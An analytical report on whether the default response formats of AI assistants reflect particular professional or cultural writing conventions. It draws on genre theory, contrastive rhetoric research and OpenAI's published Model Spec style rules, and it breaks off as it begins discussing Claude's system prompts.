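# Whose writing conventions AI assistants follow when response formats are standardized

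## Response formats and the idea of genre

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer requests in ordinary language. The same assistant can explain a tax rule, draft a condolence letter and repair code, and its answers to one type of request tend to look alike whatever the topic. When asked a factual question, it usually gives the answer first and then the reasons. It tends to present advice as numbered steps, and code as a block with a short explanation underneath. People had conventions for laying out such texts long before chatbots existed, and those conventions differ between professions, between schools and, to a degree that scholars dispute, between cultures. These differences raise the questions of whose conventions the assistants follow, how the assistants acquired them, and what happens to people who write or read differently.

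A response format is the order, layout, length and tone of an answer, apart from its content. Layout is the visible part, made up of headings, bullet points, bold type and code blocks. Assistants mostly produce it in Markdown, a plain-text notation in which two asterisks on each side of a word make it bold. Order means what comes first, especially whether the verdict precedes the reasons. A format also includes what the writer leaves out, on the assumption that the reader already knows it or would be offended to be told. These omissions are easy to overlook because nothing on the page marks them.

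The layout of a response and the order of its parts can change separately. An editor may turn a bulleted answer into paragraphs and keep its parts in the same order, so counting bullet points measures only layout.

In this report, a default is what the assistant does when nobody has asked for anything else. A template is a response format that an assistant uses, by habit or by rule, for every request of one type. If a company instructs its customer-service assistant to answer every complaint in four fixed parts, that format is a template but not the underlying model's default.

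*Genre Indicators in ChatGPT Chatbot Dialogue Steps* (Marquardt, 2024) examines 100 conversations with ChatGPT-3.5, ten for each of ten patterns, and focuses on answers for which the user had specified no style or genre. When the user wanted information or a procedure, the answer usually had three parts. It opened with a sentence giving a definition or the key fact, continued with a list or formula, and ended with an explanation, a summary or a warning. A user who asked only for the date of the Battle of Grunwald was also told about the armies and their commanders. A user who wanted to buy a book got numbered steps, beginning with choosing a book. When Marquardt asked for a colloquial style, the vocabulary changed but the sentences stayed long and complete. The sample is small and the model has long been superseded, so the details may not hold for current assistants.

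### Genre as a response to a situation

Genre theory is the study of such regularities in human writing. In this field, a genre is a recognisable type of text that a community uses to do a recurring job, such as a bug report or a sonnet, rather than a kind of novel or film, as in everyday speech.

Most scholars start from the definition of genre by Carolyn Miller, a rhetorician at North Carolina State University. She published "Genre as Social Action" in 1984 and restated its argument in *Genre as Social Action (1984), Revisited 30 Years Later (2014)*, which defines a genre as a typified response to a recurrent rhetorical situation. The situation is recurrent when people keep needing to do the same thing with words, such as writing to a colleague whose father has died. The response is typified when a community has come to treat those occasions as alike and to expect a certain kind of text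 on each. Miller wanted to define texts by the action they perform rather than sort them by content or structure, according to a profile from NC State (2014).

Miller arrived at this by studying a failure, the Environmental Impact Statement, which the United States Congress began to require in 1969 for every major federal action that would significantly affect the environment. By 1975 agencies had produced some 10,000 of them, all with the same label and the same legal function. Officials, scientists, lawyers and developers all complained that the statements were too long, full of uninterpreted data, and still not detailed enough to support a decision. By the end of 1977 opponents had filed 938 lawsuits under the law that required them. Miller concluded that the statements were not a genre, although they looked alike and the law itself had defined their situation, because their scientific,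 legal and administrative elements never combined into an action that readers could recognise and respond to.

A template is likewise a form that a person or a training process fixes for everyone. Miller's case is a reason not to assume that a template works for its readers just because it is uniform. On Miller's account, users rather than scholars recognise genres, and what users recognise depends on their culture.

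John Swales, an applied linguist, came to genre from teaching academic English, often to people with another first language. In *Genre Analysis* (1990), Swales defined a genre as a class of communicative events that share a set of communicative purposes. This definition is close to Miller's, but Swales also provides a method for analyzing texts. Its unit is the move, a stretch of text that serves one function within the genre. Miller places moves one level below genre. The textbook chapter *Genre in Linguistic Traditions* describes the usual procedure, in which the analyst identifies the community and its purpose, divides the text into moves, and then examines the grammar and vocabulary of each move.

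Swales's best-known result concerns the introductions of research articles. The model is called CARS, for "Create a Research Space", and has three moves:

1. Establishing a territory: the author claims that the topic matters, generalises about it, or reviews earlier work.
2. Establishing a niche: the author points to a gap, disputes an earlier claim, raises a question, or undertakes to continue a line of work.
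3. Occupying the niche: the author states what the present article does, and perhaps what it found and how it is organised.

The sequence reflects a view of research as competition. Swales compared scholars to a species making room for itself in a crowded habitat, and a writer who shares that view is likely to begin by showing a gap in existing research, but not every writer does so. In *Swales' Cars Model and the Metaphor of Research Space*, Adika (2014) analysed the introductions of 59 articles published between 2005 and 2010 in the *Legon Journal of the Humanities*, a Ghanaian journal. Thirty-eight had a clear second move, four implied one, and 17 had none. One author summarised earlier studies of reduplication, the copying of all or part of a word, and went straight on to announce a paper about reduplication in Ewe.

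Adika counts the omission as a weakness because readers then have to work out for themselves why the study was worth doing. That is correct by the standard of CARS. But Adika also points out that most research with the model draws on Western journals, and the count cannot show whether the 17 authors failed to make the second move or were writing for readers who did not expect it. The same ambiguity will arise whenever someone uses a model of one community's texts to grade another's, including texts written by machines. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) applies CARS to machine-written texts.

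### What a form takes for granted

Many genre scholars reject the idea that a genre is a container writers choose for something they already have to say. Anis Bawarshi argues against it at length in the chapter *The Genre Function*, using the philosopher John Searle's distinction between regulative rules, which govern an activity that would exist without them, and constitutive rules, which make the activity possible. The rules of chess are a standard example of constitutive rules. Bawarshi holds that genres are constitutive, and cites Miller's remark that in learning a genre we learn "what ends we may have". Bawarshi reads Swales, among others, as holding the regulative view.

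If a response format only regulates answers, an assistant that uses the same format for everyone has chosen only how to present them, and a reader who dislikes that format can ask for another. If the format is constitutive, it has already affected what could count as an answer.

Bawarshi's example, in the chapter *Constructing Desire*, is the medical history form that patients fill in before a first appointment. It has boxes for age, weight, past treatments and physical symptoms. Filling it in puts a person in the role of a patient whose body needs attention, and the doctor who reads it prepares to meet that patient. Patients tend to treat the space for other comments as a place to list more physical complaints, and they leave out their state of mind. This is a close reading of one form, with no comparison group who filled in a different one. Bawarshi also concedes that writers negotiate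 with genres and sometimes change them, so a form's influence on what people write can fail.

Amy Devitt's study of jury instructions is better evidence, because Devitt tried to change the form and met objections. In the section on courts in Devitt, Bawarshi and Reiff (2003), *Materiality and Genre in the Study of Discourse Communities*, Devitt describes rewriting the instructions that tell Kansas jurors how to decide on a death sentence. Jurors originally had to decide whether there were aggravating circumstances "not outweighed by" mitigating ones. Devitt proposed a plainer question, whether the mitigating circumstances outweighed the aggravating ones. The lawyers objected that this shifted the burden of proof, since the defence does not have to show that mitigating circumstances outweigh aggravating ones. The plainer wording had changed the jurors' task. In another case, a jury convicted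 a father of child endangerment after the judge told them to consider whether his baby "might" be injured. Courts take "might" in that setting to mean "probably would", but nobody had told the jurors this, and an appeals court ordered a new trial.

Specialists decide the form of jury instructions, and outsiders have to act on them. The same is true of an assistant's answers, but not of the medical form. The outsiders may have no way of knowing what they have missed. Swales, in *Worlds of Genre*, uses the term "occluded genres" for forms whose expectations are hidden from all but a few experts, and gives the example of the statement that applicants write for American graduate schools. Some departments call it a personal statement, which suggests a life story, and others a statement of purpose, which suggests a research plan. Many of the people who judge it are looking for a memorable opening,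 which applicants can't learn from either name.

None of this proves the constitutive view for every layer of every format. A bold heading seems unlikely to change what a writer can say in a recipe. The order of the material and what the format leaves out are more likely to do so.

### One question in three shapes

In *Generative AI Does All the Work for the Writer*, Anson and Cole (2026) asked ChatGPT for an advertisement for a used ten-speed bicycle. It produced a cheerful opening, a long list of features with blanks for brand and price, and a closing invitation to get in touch. They then sketched how a person might write the ad for eBay, giving the model, condition and firm price, and for a local newspaper, describing the bicycle as a beloved family possession. The writer of each version expects a different buyer. Advice on whether to repair or replace a ten-year-old washing machine similarly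 depends on who the writer expects to read it.

The first answer opens with "Replace it." Three bullets follow: the machine is near the end of its usual life, a major repair may cost half the price of a new one, and newer models use less water. The answer is structured like an office briefing note, which a subordinate writes for a busy manager who has to make a decision. The writer assumes that the reader will act on the verdict, trusts whoever gives it, and is in roughly average circumstances. If the machine belongs to a landlord, the advice is useless, and nothing in the layout would reveal the problem.

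A second version of the answer puts the reasoning before the verdict. Ten years is fairly old for a washing machine, but age alone doesn't decide whether to replace it, because a worn belt is cheap to replace and a failed drum bearing is not. A roar during the spin cycle suggests a failed bearing, so a machine that roars probably needs replacing. Otherwise, a repair is worth trying. A mathematics teacher who tells pupils to show their working wants something like this, and so does a marker of school essays that build to a conclusion. This format suits a reader who is willing to wait for the verdict and wants to be able to judge the next broken appliance alone, but it may not suit someone with a flooded kitchen.

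The reply might instead ask questions before giving any advice, such as what exactly the machine is doing, whether anyone has quoted for the repair, and who owns it. Doctors begin this way when taking a history, and so do reference librarians who suspect that a visitor's question is not quite the one the visitor needs answered. Whoever replies this way expects the asker to have the missing facts, be willing to share them and come back for another round. Some people will find the questions attentive, while others will feel interrogated over what they thought was a simple request.

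All three answers could be based on the same knowledge of washing machines, yet they give different advice. The briefing note gives a verdict for the average case, the worked reasoning gives one that depends on a condition, and the questions postpone the verdict. An answer-first format can also include a condition, as a defender of the container view could point out, such as "Replace it if the bearing has gone." But the writer must then either explain what a bearing is, which makes the answer longer, or rely on the reader to know.

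### How a format enters a model, and how to tell whose it is

An assistant can acquire a format at several stages. The model first learns to predict existing text, and so picks up the forms that are common there. Developers then train it on example answers that show what a reply should look like. In preference training, they adjust it towards the answers that human or machine judges choose from several. A developer may also put standing instructions about format in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's first message. It is hard to tell how much each stage contributes. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) reports a consistent difference between models and people in the use of words of obligation such as "need to", but leaves open how much of it comes from the training text and how much from later alignment.

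In this report, a convention is "encoded" in an assistant when the assistant follows it by default across many topics because of something that happened at one of these stages, whether or not anyone intended it.

Resemblance alone does not show whose convention a chatbot follows. In conversations with a chatbot, Marquardt observes that many of its answers follow the paragraph that American and British schools teach, with an introductory sentence, an elaboration and a conclusion, and takes this as a sign that English probably dominated the training text. That may well be so, but Marquardt also matches the longer answers to a type of school essay with an introduction, a body and a conclusion, and cites studies of Polish pupils' essays for the pattern. The three-part structure therefore has at least two possible sources in Marquardt's article alone.

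A stronger case would identify features found in one community's texts but not in those of the other candidate communities. It would also show how those features reached the model, such as through a written rule from the developer or through judges who learned to write in a particular school system. The best evidence of a format's origin would come from an experiment in which researchers changed the judges or the example answers, kept everything else the same, and saw the format change accordingly.

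A response format may also combine conventions from several sources. When Marquardt asked whether it is better to fight, flee or surrender, the chatbot gave a numbered list framed like a school essay and ended by recommending a consultation with lawyers, security specialists or psychotherapists, as an advice leaflet might. New genres do grow out of old ones, and Miller cites the historian of writing Charles Bazerman on the letter as an ancestor of the patent, the contract and the scientific article.

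It is harder to say whether the chatbot answer has become a genre. Swales notes in *Genre and Engagement* that analysts now readily apply the term to spoken dialogue, so being half of a conversation does not rule it out. But Miller and Dawn Shepherd, who first studied the blog as one genre, later found that personal diaries and political commentary served quite different purposes despite sharing links, time stamps and reverse chronological order. They concluded that the blog was a medium that could carry several genres, and suspected that people often confuse medium with genre while a medium is new. The chat window may be another such medium. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* that ChatGPT adapts its style to the kind of text requested, but varies less between kinds than human writers do. That would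 fit a single house style used across many genres at least as well as it fits a new genre.

A note from the University of Waterloo's *New Article* (2024) introduces the term "synthetic genres" and suggests that machine-written texts, once they circulate, could in turn influence the forms people use. If that happens, similarities between assistants' answers and recent human texts will no longer show where a convention began, so researchers will need human writing from before the assistants to trace it.

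## How writing conventions differ between cultures, and the dispute over such claims

Anyone who argues that an assistant's formats favour one culture needs to know how much writing differs between cultures. Since the 1960s, scholars of contrastive rhetoric have studied how the organisation of texts varies between languages and cultures. The field's best-known claims have not held up well, and much of the criticism has come from its own scholars.

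### Straight lines, zigzags and spirals

The field began with a teaching problem at American universities, where foreign students who had mastered English grammar kept getting their papers back with comments such as "Lacks organization". In *Cultural thought patterns in intercultural education*, Robert Kaplan (1966) agreed that the papers were out of focus, but he thought the students were following "a rhetoric and a sequence of thought" that English readers did not expect. He argued that culture shapes people's logic, in the everyday sense of the word, and that their logic shapes how they build a paragraph.

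Over two years Kaplan collected about 700 compositions by foreign students and excluded about 100 from language groups too small to analyse. Of the other 598, 129 were by speakers of Semitic languages (nearly all Arabic), 381 by students from East and Southeast Asia, and 88 by speakers of Romance languages. He compared them with a model English paragraph that states its topic, divides it, supports each division with examples and contains nothing else. He also accepted the reverse order, with the examples first and the general statement last.

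He found that Arabic speakers built paragraphs from parallel clauses joined by words like "and" and "but". One student's 210-word story about earning a bicycle contained thirteen such words. "Some Oriental writing", he wrote, circled its subject without addressing it directly, and he described this with W. B. Yeats's line about "turning and turning in a widening gyre". In his account, French and Spanish writers were freer to digress, and Russian writers packed long sentences with asides. He then drew the five patterns: a straight line for English, a zigzag for Semitic languages, a spiral for "Oriental" ones, and a crooked line each for Romance languages and Russian.

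Kaplan's evidence is thin for a study of 598 essays. He does not say how many essays followed each pattern. His only example of the spiral is a short composition by a Korean student, whose English he describes as weaker than that of his other examples. He says in a footnote that "Oriental" means Chinese and Korean but not Japanese, although Japanese students wrote 135 of the 381 Asian essays. He based the Russian pattern on a single translated paragraph about Khrushchev's fall, because he had discarded the only essay by a Russian student. He took the English pattern from composition textbooks and a paragraph by the Victorian historian Macaulay, and had no essays by American students for comparison.

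Kaplan wrote that his drawings showed the patterns only "superficially" and that any serious comparison would need far more accurate descriptions. He also noted that Ezra Pound wrote circular paragraphs in English and William Faulkner wildly digressive ones. *Contrastive Rhetoric and the Japanese Writer of EFL* (Mok, 1993) reports that by 1987 he held that every written language allows all the patterns but prefers some of them. This claim is much weaker than his original one, and more plausible.

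### Who does the work, the writer or the reader

John Hinds, a linguist who specialised in Japanese, analysed articles from a major Japanese newspaper to find out how Japanese writers organise prose in their own language (Brooks, 2012, *Contrastive Rhetoric and What it Can Teach Us About Using Students' L1*). He thought essays written in a second language were the wrong evidence for this. In 1987 he proposed a distinction, still in use, between writer-responsible and reader-responsible prose. In writer-responsible prose, the writer is at fault if the reader gets lost, so the writer supplies background, transitions and a plainly stated point. In reader-responsible prose, the writer may hint, and the reader expects to make the connections. Hinds classed English as writer-responsible and Japanese as reader-responsible. As Mok describes his account, Japanese writers assume that readers already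 share much of their knowledge, and readers enjoy what is left unsaid.

The college textbook chapter *Whose Job Is It to Make "Good" Writing?* tells students, as an example, that English readers of a paper on climate change expect the writer to explain what climate change is, while Chinese or Japanese readers might feel insulted by the explanation. The chapter presents this as a fact about nationalities, and most students will probably remember it that way.

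Hinds also brought a traditional four-part order to the attention of English-speaking scholars. It comes from classical Chinese poetry, and its name is *qi-cheng-zhuan-he* in Chinese and *ki-sho-ten-ketsu* in Japanese:

1. *Ki* introduces a topic.
2. *Sho* develops it.
3. *Ten* turns to something with only an indirect connection to it.
4. *Ketsu* brings everything together.

The last part differs from an English conclusion. It need not be decisive, and may only raise a doubt or ask a question, as Bradley, in *The Value of Contrastive Rhetoric in the Japanese EFL Classroom*, explains. Accounts differ on where the main point goes. *Kishoutenketsu and the 5-Paragraph Essay* puts it in the third part, whereas Hinds described it more loosely as often hidden somewhere inside the text. An invented passage in this order might run as follows:

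> The council put twelve lamps along the river path in spring. People who used to walk home by the main road now take the path. Joggers come out after supper, and the café by the bridge stays open until ten. A neighbour counts the bats at the old mill every summer. Last year there were forty, and this year there are six. The lamps have a switch. Who walks by the river at three in the morning?

A thesis-first version uses the same facts:

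> The council should switch off the river-path lamps at midnight. They are driving away the bats at the old mill, which have fallen from forty to six since the lamps went up. Few people would miss the light, because the walkers, joggers and café customers who benefit from it have gone home by then.

The thesis-first version states that the lamps caused the decline and that hardly anyone needs them after midnight. The four-part version states neither, and leaves readers free to infer both claims or not. Readers who expect a thesis may take the bats for a digression, while those who expect a turn may find the thesis-first version blunt.

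Hinds had some evidence that readers differ in this way. According to Bradley, English-speaking readers consistently scored English translations of such Japanese texts lower than Japanese readers did. But translation may remove cues that held the originals together, so the scores don't isolate the effect of order.

It is also unclear how often anyone writes in the four-part order now. Japanese schools still introduce it, but Mok reports that modern prose rarely follows it. She also notes that another traditional pattern, *jo-ha-kyu*, runs fairly directly from introduction to climax. Brooks adds that most pupils who learned *ki-sho-ten-ketsu* would have used it for stories, not arguments. In China and Hong Kong, Ron and Suzanne Scollon compared reports of one news story in fourteen newspapers, four of them in English. According to Ulla Connor's summary in *New Directions in Contrastive Rhetoric*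 (2002), some stories in each language used the four-part order and others did not. The clearest difference was in quotation. The English-language papers made it plain who had said what, while in the Chinese-language ones it was often hard to tell.

Hinds's distinction has been tested surprisingly little. More than thirty years after he proposed it, Salski and Dolgikh (2018), in *Reader Versus Writer Responsibility Revisited*, noted how little research there was on what makes a language, or even a text, reader-responsible or writer-responsible. It seems safer to apply the distinction to texts than to languages, because in a given text one can check how much background the writer explains, how many connecting words the writer uses, and where the main point appears.

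### High and low context

The anthropologist Edward Hall had already made a similar distinction for communication in general, most fully in *Beyond Culture* (1976). In a high-context exchange, most of the information is in the situation or in what the two people already know, while in a low-context exchange nearly all of it is in the words. Hall's examples were twins who grew up together (high-context) and two lawyers in a courtroom (low-context). He also ranked whole cultures on this scale, with Japan near the high end and the German-speaking Swiss at the low end, but he based the ranking on observation, not on measurements of texts.

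The illustration is more convincing than the ranking because it concerns how much two people share, which varies even for one person, who might talk to a twin at breakfast and to another lawyer an hour later. A chatbot answering a stranger's first question shares almost no history with that person, wherever the person lives. That alone is a reason to spell things out, so an explicit answer isn't by itself a sign of American or northern European habits. It would be stronger evidence of those habits if the assistant kept explaining things after the user had supplied plenty of context.

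### Differences within Europe

Conventions also differ within "Western" writing. Kaplan's own drawings separate English from French, Spanish and Russian. He traced the English order to an "Anglo-European" tradition running from Greece through Rome and medieval Europe, but he had set aside essays from groups that supplied too few, including the three by German speakers and one each by a Dane and a Finn.

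Later researchers partly filled this gap by studying professional writing. Eija Ventola and Anna Mauranen compared scientific articles by Finnish and native English-speaking researchers and found that the Finns used fewer and less varied connecting words. Mauranen also found that Finnish writers put their main point later and used less metatext, or text about the text, such as "the next section explains why". Connor and colleagues found the same difficulties in Finnish grant proposals. On these measures the Finns look rather like Hinds's Japanese writers, although a map like Kaplan's would not group the two cultures together. Comparisons of Polish and English research articles likewise found the English ones more direct and assertive.

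A complaint that assistants write in a Western way needs to be more specific, because a style that puts the main point first and signposts heavily may be as foreign to a Finnish scientist as to a Japanese essayist.

### The case against national patterns

Hinds was right to worry about essays in a second language, because a student who struggles for vocabulary may write a disjointed paragraph for reasons unrelated to home conventions. Bernard Mohan and Winnie Lo, whose 1985 study Bradley describes, concluded that Chinese students had trouble with English essay structure because they lacked writing practice, not because their culture organised ideas differently. In a 1998 study of 48 Japanese university students, which Brooks reports, Ryuko Kubota found several patterns of organisation and almost no harmful carry-over from Japanese. Students who wrote well in Japanese also tended to write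 well in English.

Some evidence supports the other side. In a 1983 study that Brooks cites, Achiba and Kuromiya sorted compositions by Japanese students into five patterns. The English compositions were 34% linear and 27% circular, while the Japanese ones were 29% linear and 46% circular. The circular pattern was more common in Japanese than in English, but more than half of the Japanese compositions did not follow it. Hiroe Kobayashi, whose 1984 study Bradley summarises, found that students in Japan carried Japanese patterns into their English more often than Japanese students in the United States did. The habit weakens after a period at a foreign university, so it looks more like a result of training than a way of thinking.

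Other critics objected to the labels themselves. In 1997 Ruth Spack attacked the practice of classifying students by their first language, and Vivian Zamel attacked the tendency to treat cultures as "discrete, discontinuous, and predictable", as Connor quotes her. In 2004 Kubota and Al Lehner also criticized how contrastive rhetoric treated English. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Does CR care about WEs?* (2011), they draw on the linguist Yamuna Kachru to argue that the field took its picture of English from style manuals and textbooks, made the "native" reader the judge, and ignored the English of former British colonies such as India. It therefore treated Indian writers of English, if it included them at all, as departing from a norm.

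Describing a form of writing can easily lead to ranking the people who use it. When Kaplan discussed his Korean student, he considered whether Korean culture might lack the ability to abstract, and decided that this was unlikely because there was so much Korean art. Mok warns against judging Japanese logic by English standards, but a few pages later tells teachers not to assume that Japanese students already think critically. The students' essays could not support either idea, because at most they showed where the writers had put their main point.

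Researchers differ even in how they describe English. A 1982 study by Cheng, which Mok cites, described native speakers' English prose as a series of concentric circles around a central theme, which is close to the shape Kaplan had used only for Chinese and Korean.

Schooling, genre and period explain much of the remaining difference. William Eggington found that Korean academics who had studied in the United States wrote in a linear style, while those who hadn't studied there wrote in a more traditional one. As Bradley notes, both groups were Korean and wrote academic prose. Japanese high schools began teaching linear argument after new Ministry of Education guidelines in 1947. According to Brooks, guides to writing essays in Japanese now almost always teach Japanese pupils to open with a thesis. One is titled *How to Write Successful Short Essays: Yes or No, Decide Your Position First*.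 A Japanese student might therefore find an assistant's answer-first format familiar from these guides.

Genre can reverse the expected pattern. According to Connor, Zhu analyzed 20 sales letters from mainland China and found that they developed in a straight line. Some genres have no counterpart in another culture. Bradley reports that Kachru gives the examples of the Hindi horoscope, which has no European parallel, and the Anglo-American written invitation, which has no Indian one. Forms also change within a few years. Connor and Thomas Upton studied job application letters by Finnish, Flemish and American writers over a decade and found that the groups grew more alike. They suspected that a common international form was emerging, years before chatbots could have contributed to it.

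### Connor's reply and the turn to matched texts

Connor was the field's main defender and also helped reform it. She had come to it as a Finnish graduate student in the United States, where she found it hard to write papers in English although she had written them without trouble at home. In her 2002 reply to the critics, she conceded that contrastive rhetoric had mostly treated cultures as fixed and national, as had her own definition of culture. But she denied that researchers blamed every difference on nationality, saying they had also looked at schooling, academic discipline, genre and mismatched expectations. She cited the linguist Deborah Tannen's argument that ignoring cultural differences leads to misreading, and so to another kind of discrimination.

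Connor's best example comes from the 1990s, when her team taught Finnish scientists to write European Union grant proposals in the Anglo-American style that the EU expected, and advised them to follow Finnish expectations when applying to Finnish agencies. Refusing to teach the Anglo-American style in the name of cultural respect would have cost the scientists money. The project also complicated her position. Because the proposals' judges came from all over the EU, she concluded that there might be no English norm left to teach, and that perhaps a "Eurorhetoric" was forming instead.

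Her later answer to Kubota and Lehner is less persuasive. In the extract that *Does CR care about WEs?* reproduces, she points out that her 1996 book already named international Englishes as one of five directions for research. This shows that she knew about the gap, but not that the field had filled it.

From 2004 Connor called the field intercultural rhetoric instead of contrastive rhetoric. In an interview with Moreno and Suárez (*From contrastive to intercultural rhetoric*, 2005), she explained that the word "contrastive" pushed researchers towards differences and could make one language look inferior. She wanted the new name to also cover how people adapt to each other. She had studied one such case, a Finnish fish broker who traded with buyers and sellers in Germany, Japan, Britain and Estonia. They all used English and adjusted their style as they went.

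A change of name would matter little without better comparisons. *From Contrastive to Intercultural Rhetoric* (Moreno and Burgess, 2026) describes one such comparison, in which Ana Moreno studied how social scientists promote their own research in English and in Spanish. She paired articles from English-medium and Spanish-medium journals, matching them by type of study, field, period, general topic and other features, and compared only their discussion and closing sections. Expert writers had written all the articles in the language of the journal, so weak command of a second language was a much less likely explanation for any differences than it was in the essays Kaplan studied.

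The English articles contained many more positive statements about the authors' own work, while the Spanish ones contained more statements of what the study contributed. Statements about practical uses were more common in English overall, but mainly in psychology, sociology and education; in business and economics they were rare in both languages. No single national trait, such as modesty, predicts all three results. Moreno attributes the first to a stronger norm of academic modesty in Spanish. The counts are consistent with that interpretation but do not establish it. She also suggests that Spanish research policy, which for a long time did not reward practical impact, may explain why the economics articles rarely mentioned practical uses.

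Findings like these can be used to judge assistants because each covers a specific genre in a specific setting and can be rechecked. Connor summarises another, Kong's 1998 study of business request letters. Chinese letters from Hong Kong companies delayed the request and justified it throughout, while letters by native English speakers made it more directly. Kong attributed the difference to what each group expected of a business relationship, not to the structure of either language. If Hong Kong firms still write this way, an assistant that opens every such letter with the request is following another group's convention. The study would not justify putting the point last for every user with a Chinese name, which would apply Kaplan's spiral to all of them.

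## What developers' published instructions prescribe

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both publish instructions they give their models, including rules about how an answer should look and what should come first. Genre scholars normally have to infer a community's expectations from its texts, but these developers have written some of theirs down, so one can examine which kinds of human writing the rules describe.

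OpenAI's Model Spec is a long public description of how the company wants its models to behave. Many of its rules include invented conversations that compare a good reply with one or more bad ones. The main style rules kept the same wording from April to October 2025, but OpenAI has since cut many of them. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced on 29 October 2026 that the company had reorganised the document around five values. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped most of the style rules, while Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says it retired "much of the detailed style guidance". The 2025 wording therefore shows what OpenAI asked for then, and some of it may no longer be in force.

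In the April version, OpenAI (2025) explained why it sets defaults. When a user asks for code, for example, the assistant could explain the code at length or just deliver it. A model could in theory work out which to do from general principles, but OpenAI thought this impractical in the middle of a conversation and likely to make the model less predictable. This reasoning supports having a default but doesn't favour any particular one.

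### The answer before the reasons

In the October version, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to answer questions directly instead of listing facts and, where appropriate, to follow the answer with a rationale and the alternatives it had considered. In the first example, a user asks for the capital of France. The good reply names Paris in a single sentence. The bad one describes France's location in Western Europe, then its history, food, art and architecture, and names Paris only in the last sentence.

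The bad reply resembles the opening of an encyclopaedia article, or of a school essay that moves from the general to the particular, while the good one is what someone at an information desk would say. But the pair is a weak argument for answering first, because the remarks about food and art would be useless anywhere in the reply. A fairer test would use a reply that delays the answer to give information the reader needs. For example, someone who asks for the capital of Bolivia may be better off learning first that the constitution names Sucre but the government sits in La Paz.

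In the second, harder example, a user asks how many piano tuners there are in Chicago, a classic exercise usually associated with the physicist Enrico Fermi. Teachers set it because hardly anyone knows the answer, so pupils have to estimate it from guesses about the population, the number of pianos and how often a piano needs tuning. In a classroom, making these guesses is the point of the exercise. OpenAI's preferred reply gives the number first, "probably about 100", and then the assumptions. A reply that works through the assumptions before reaching the same number has "minor issues". A reply that gives only the number counts as a violation, and so does one that explains its assumptions but gives an absurd answer of a million.

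This ranking puts the convention of the briefing note first and the mathematics teacher's order second. Soldiers, management consultants and journalists, among others, are taught to lead with the conclusion. OpenAI does not name any of these professions as its model, so the link is an inference from resemblance. Journalism seems the weakest candidate, because a news report opens with the most important facts but doesn't normally go on to defend them or list rejected alternatives, as a memo recommending a decision does.

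OpenAI allowed an exception for models that cannot reason in hidden text before they reply. On a hard problem, such a model could try one strategy and then another in the reply itself, because avoiding errors mattered more than directness. A model with hidden reasoning can work through the problem before replying and put the result first, as an analyst does in a memo. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company removed outdated guidance for "pre-reasoning models" in August 2026, which may have included this exception. As models gain hidden reasoning, there is less technical reason to show the working first, though a reader who wants to learn the method still has a reason to ask for it.

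### Rules from the office and the software trade

OpenAI also told the assistant to use bold type, italics and bulleted lists "judiciously", to help the user scan the response. People scan when they are looking for one part of a text, such as a manual or web page. Guides to writing for the web have given similar advice since the 1990s, and plain-language guides for government agencies also recommend headings and lists. The rule could have come from either, or from technical documentation. The Spec doesn't support this rule with studies of whether scannable text helps readers.

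The rule to write in Markdown has a much clearer origin. John Gruber, a blogger, released the notation in 2004 for people who write for the web, and programmers adopted it for documentation. OpenAI's version of the rule adds LaTeX, which mathematicians and physicists use to typeset formulas, and requires every code block to begin with the name of its programming language. In the Spec's example, a user who asks for the derivative of x² gets a lead-in sentence and then the formula on its own line, as in a textbook. Although the notation comes from bloggers, programmers and mathematicians, the amount of formatting may not, since Markdown also allows plain paragraphs and OpenAI may have chosen it simply because its chat window can display it.

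Under OpenAI's rule on tone, the assistant should sound "like a colleague, rather than a close personal friend", and its replies should be polite enough to show to a coworker, a teacher or a doctor. By default it should assume a professional environment. If a user types "Hello", the assistant should reply with a courteous offer of help. Replying "Yo!" violates the rule unless the user opened with a similar greeting. The word "colleague" doesn't settle how formal to be, because colleagues use first names in some offices and titles in others, and anyone writing Japanese or Korean has to choose a level of politeness in almost every sentence. OpenAI illustrates the rule only with exchanges in English.

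Under another rule, assistants should prefer to produce an "immediately usable artifact", such as code that runs or a complete email, rather than a partial one. This resembles how consultants and contractors hand over finished work. In September 2025, when OpenAI added rules for assistants that act on a user's behalf, it compared such an assistant to a consultant working for a client under an agreed scope. That comparison only loosely supports a possible link to consulting, because those rules concern permission to act, not how finished the work should be.

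A teacher often withholds the finished product, and the Spec allows an assistant to do the same. In one example, OpenAI describes an algebra tutor that a developer has told to give only hints, and the tutor keeps giving hints when the pupil demands the full solution. But the developer has to request this behavior. By default, the assistant delivers finished work, as a contractor would. Writing a complete email also involves choices that a rough draft would leave open. If a user wants to ask a supplier for a discount, the assistant has to decide whether to put the request in the first line or after a justification. Kong's Hong Kong letters differed from those by native English speakers in where they placed the request.

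OpenAI notes that redundant text wastes users' waiting and reading time. It also notes that such text wastes money, because developers generally pay for a model's output by the token, a unit about the size of a short word. This reason for brevity does not come from any profession's idea of good prose.

### Speech, grief and refusals

The same Spec prescribes quite different forms for voice conversations. If a user asks what to consider when planning a thirtieth birthday party, the assistant should mention a few considerations and ask whether the user wants the full list or has something specific to start with, rather than recite a long list. This is closer to how a librarian asks questions before answering than to a briefing note. If a user asks for a detailed explanation of the causes of the First World War, the assistant should explain them in connected paragraphs.

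OpenAI's published instructions include an example in which a user's father died the year before and the user's friends seem tired of hearing about it. The reply presented as good expresses sympathy and says that grief often lasts longer than people expect. It then suggests a support group, a therapist, a journal, or a project in the father's memory, such as a photo album or a tree, and ends by offering to listen. OpenAI approves of it for "offering potential paths forward". Although the reply is laid out like a letter from a friend, without bullets or headings, its contents are closer to an advice leaflet. Someone following another convention of condolence might stop after the sympathy, ask what the father was like, or offer a prayer.

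In April 2025, OpenAI instructed its assistant to refuse requests in about one sentence, with a brief apology and statement that it could not help. By October, OpenAI typically wanted a short explanation followed by whatever help was still permissible. In the earlier version, a user who asked for racist jokes got only a refusal. In the later one, the assistant also said that it doesn't insult people for their race or ethnicity and offered some harmless jokes. The older form resembles a clerk turning down an application, and the newer one resembles a shop assistant suggesting an alternative to an out-of-stock item, though OpenAI cites neither as a model.

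### Claude and the bullet point

Anthropic publishes the system prompts it uses for Claude's website and phone apps. The prompts are in English even in the German and Spanish versions of its documentation, and their formatting rules do not distinguish between languages.

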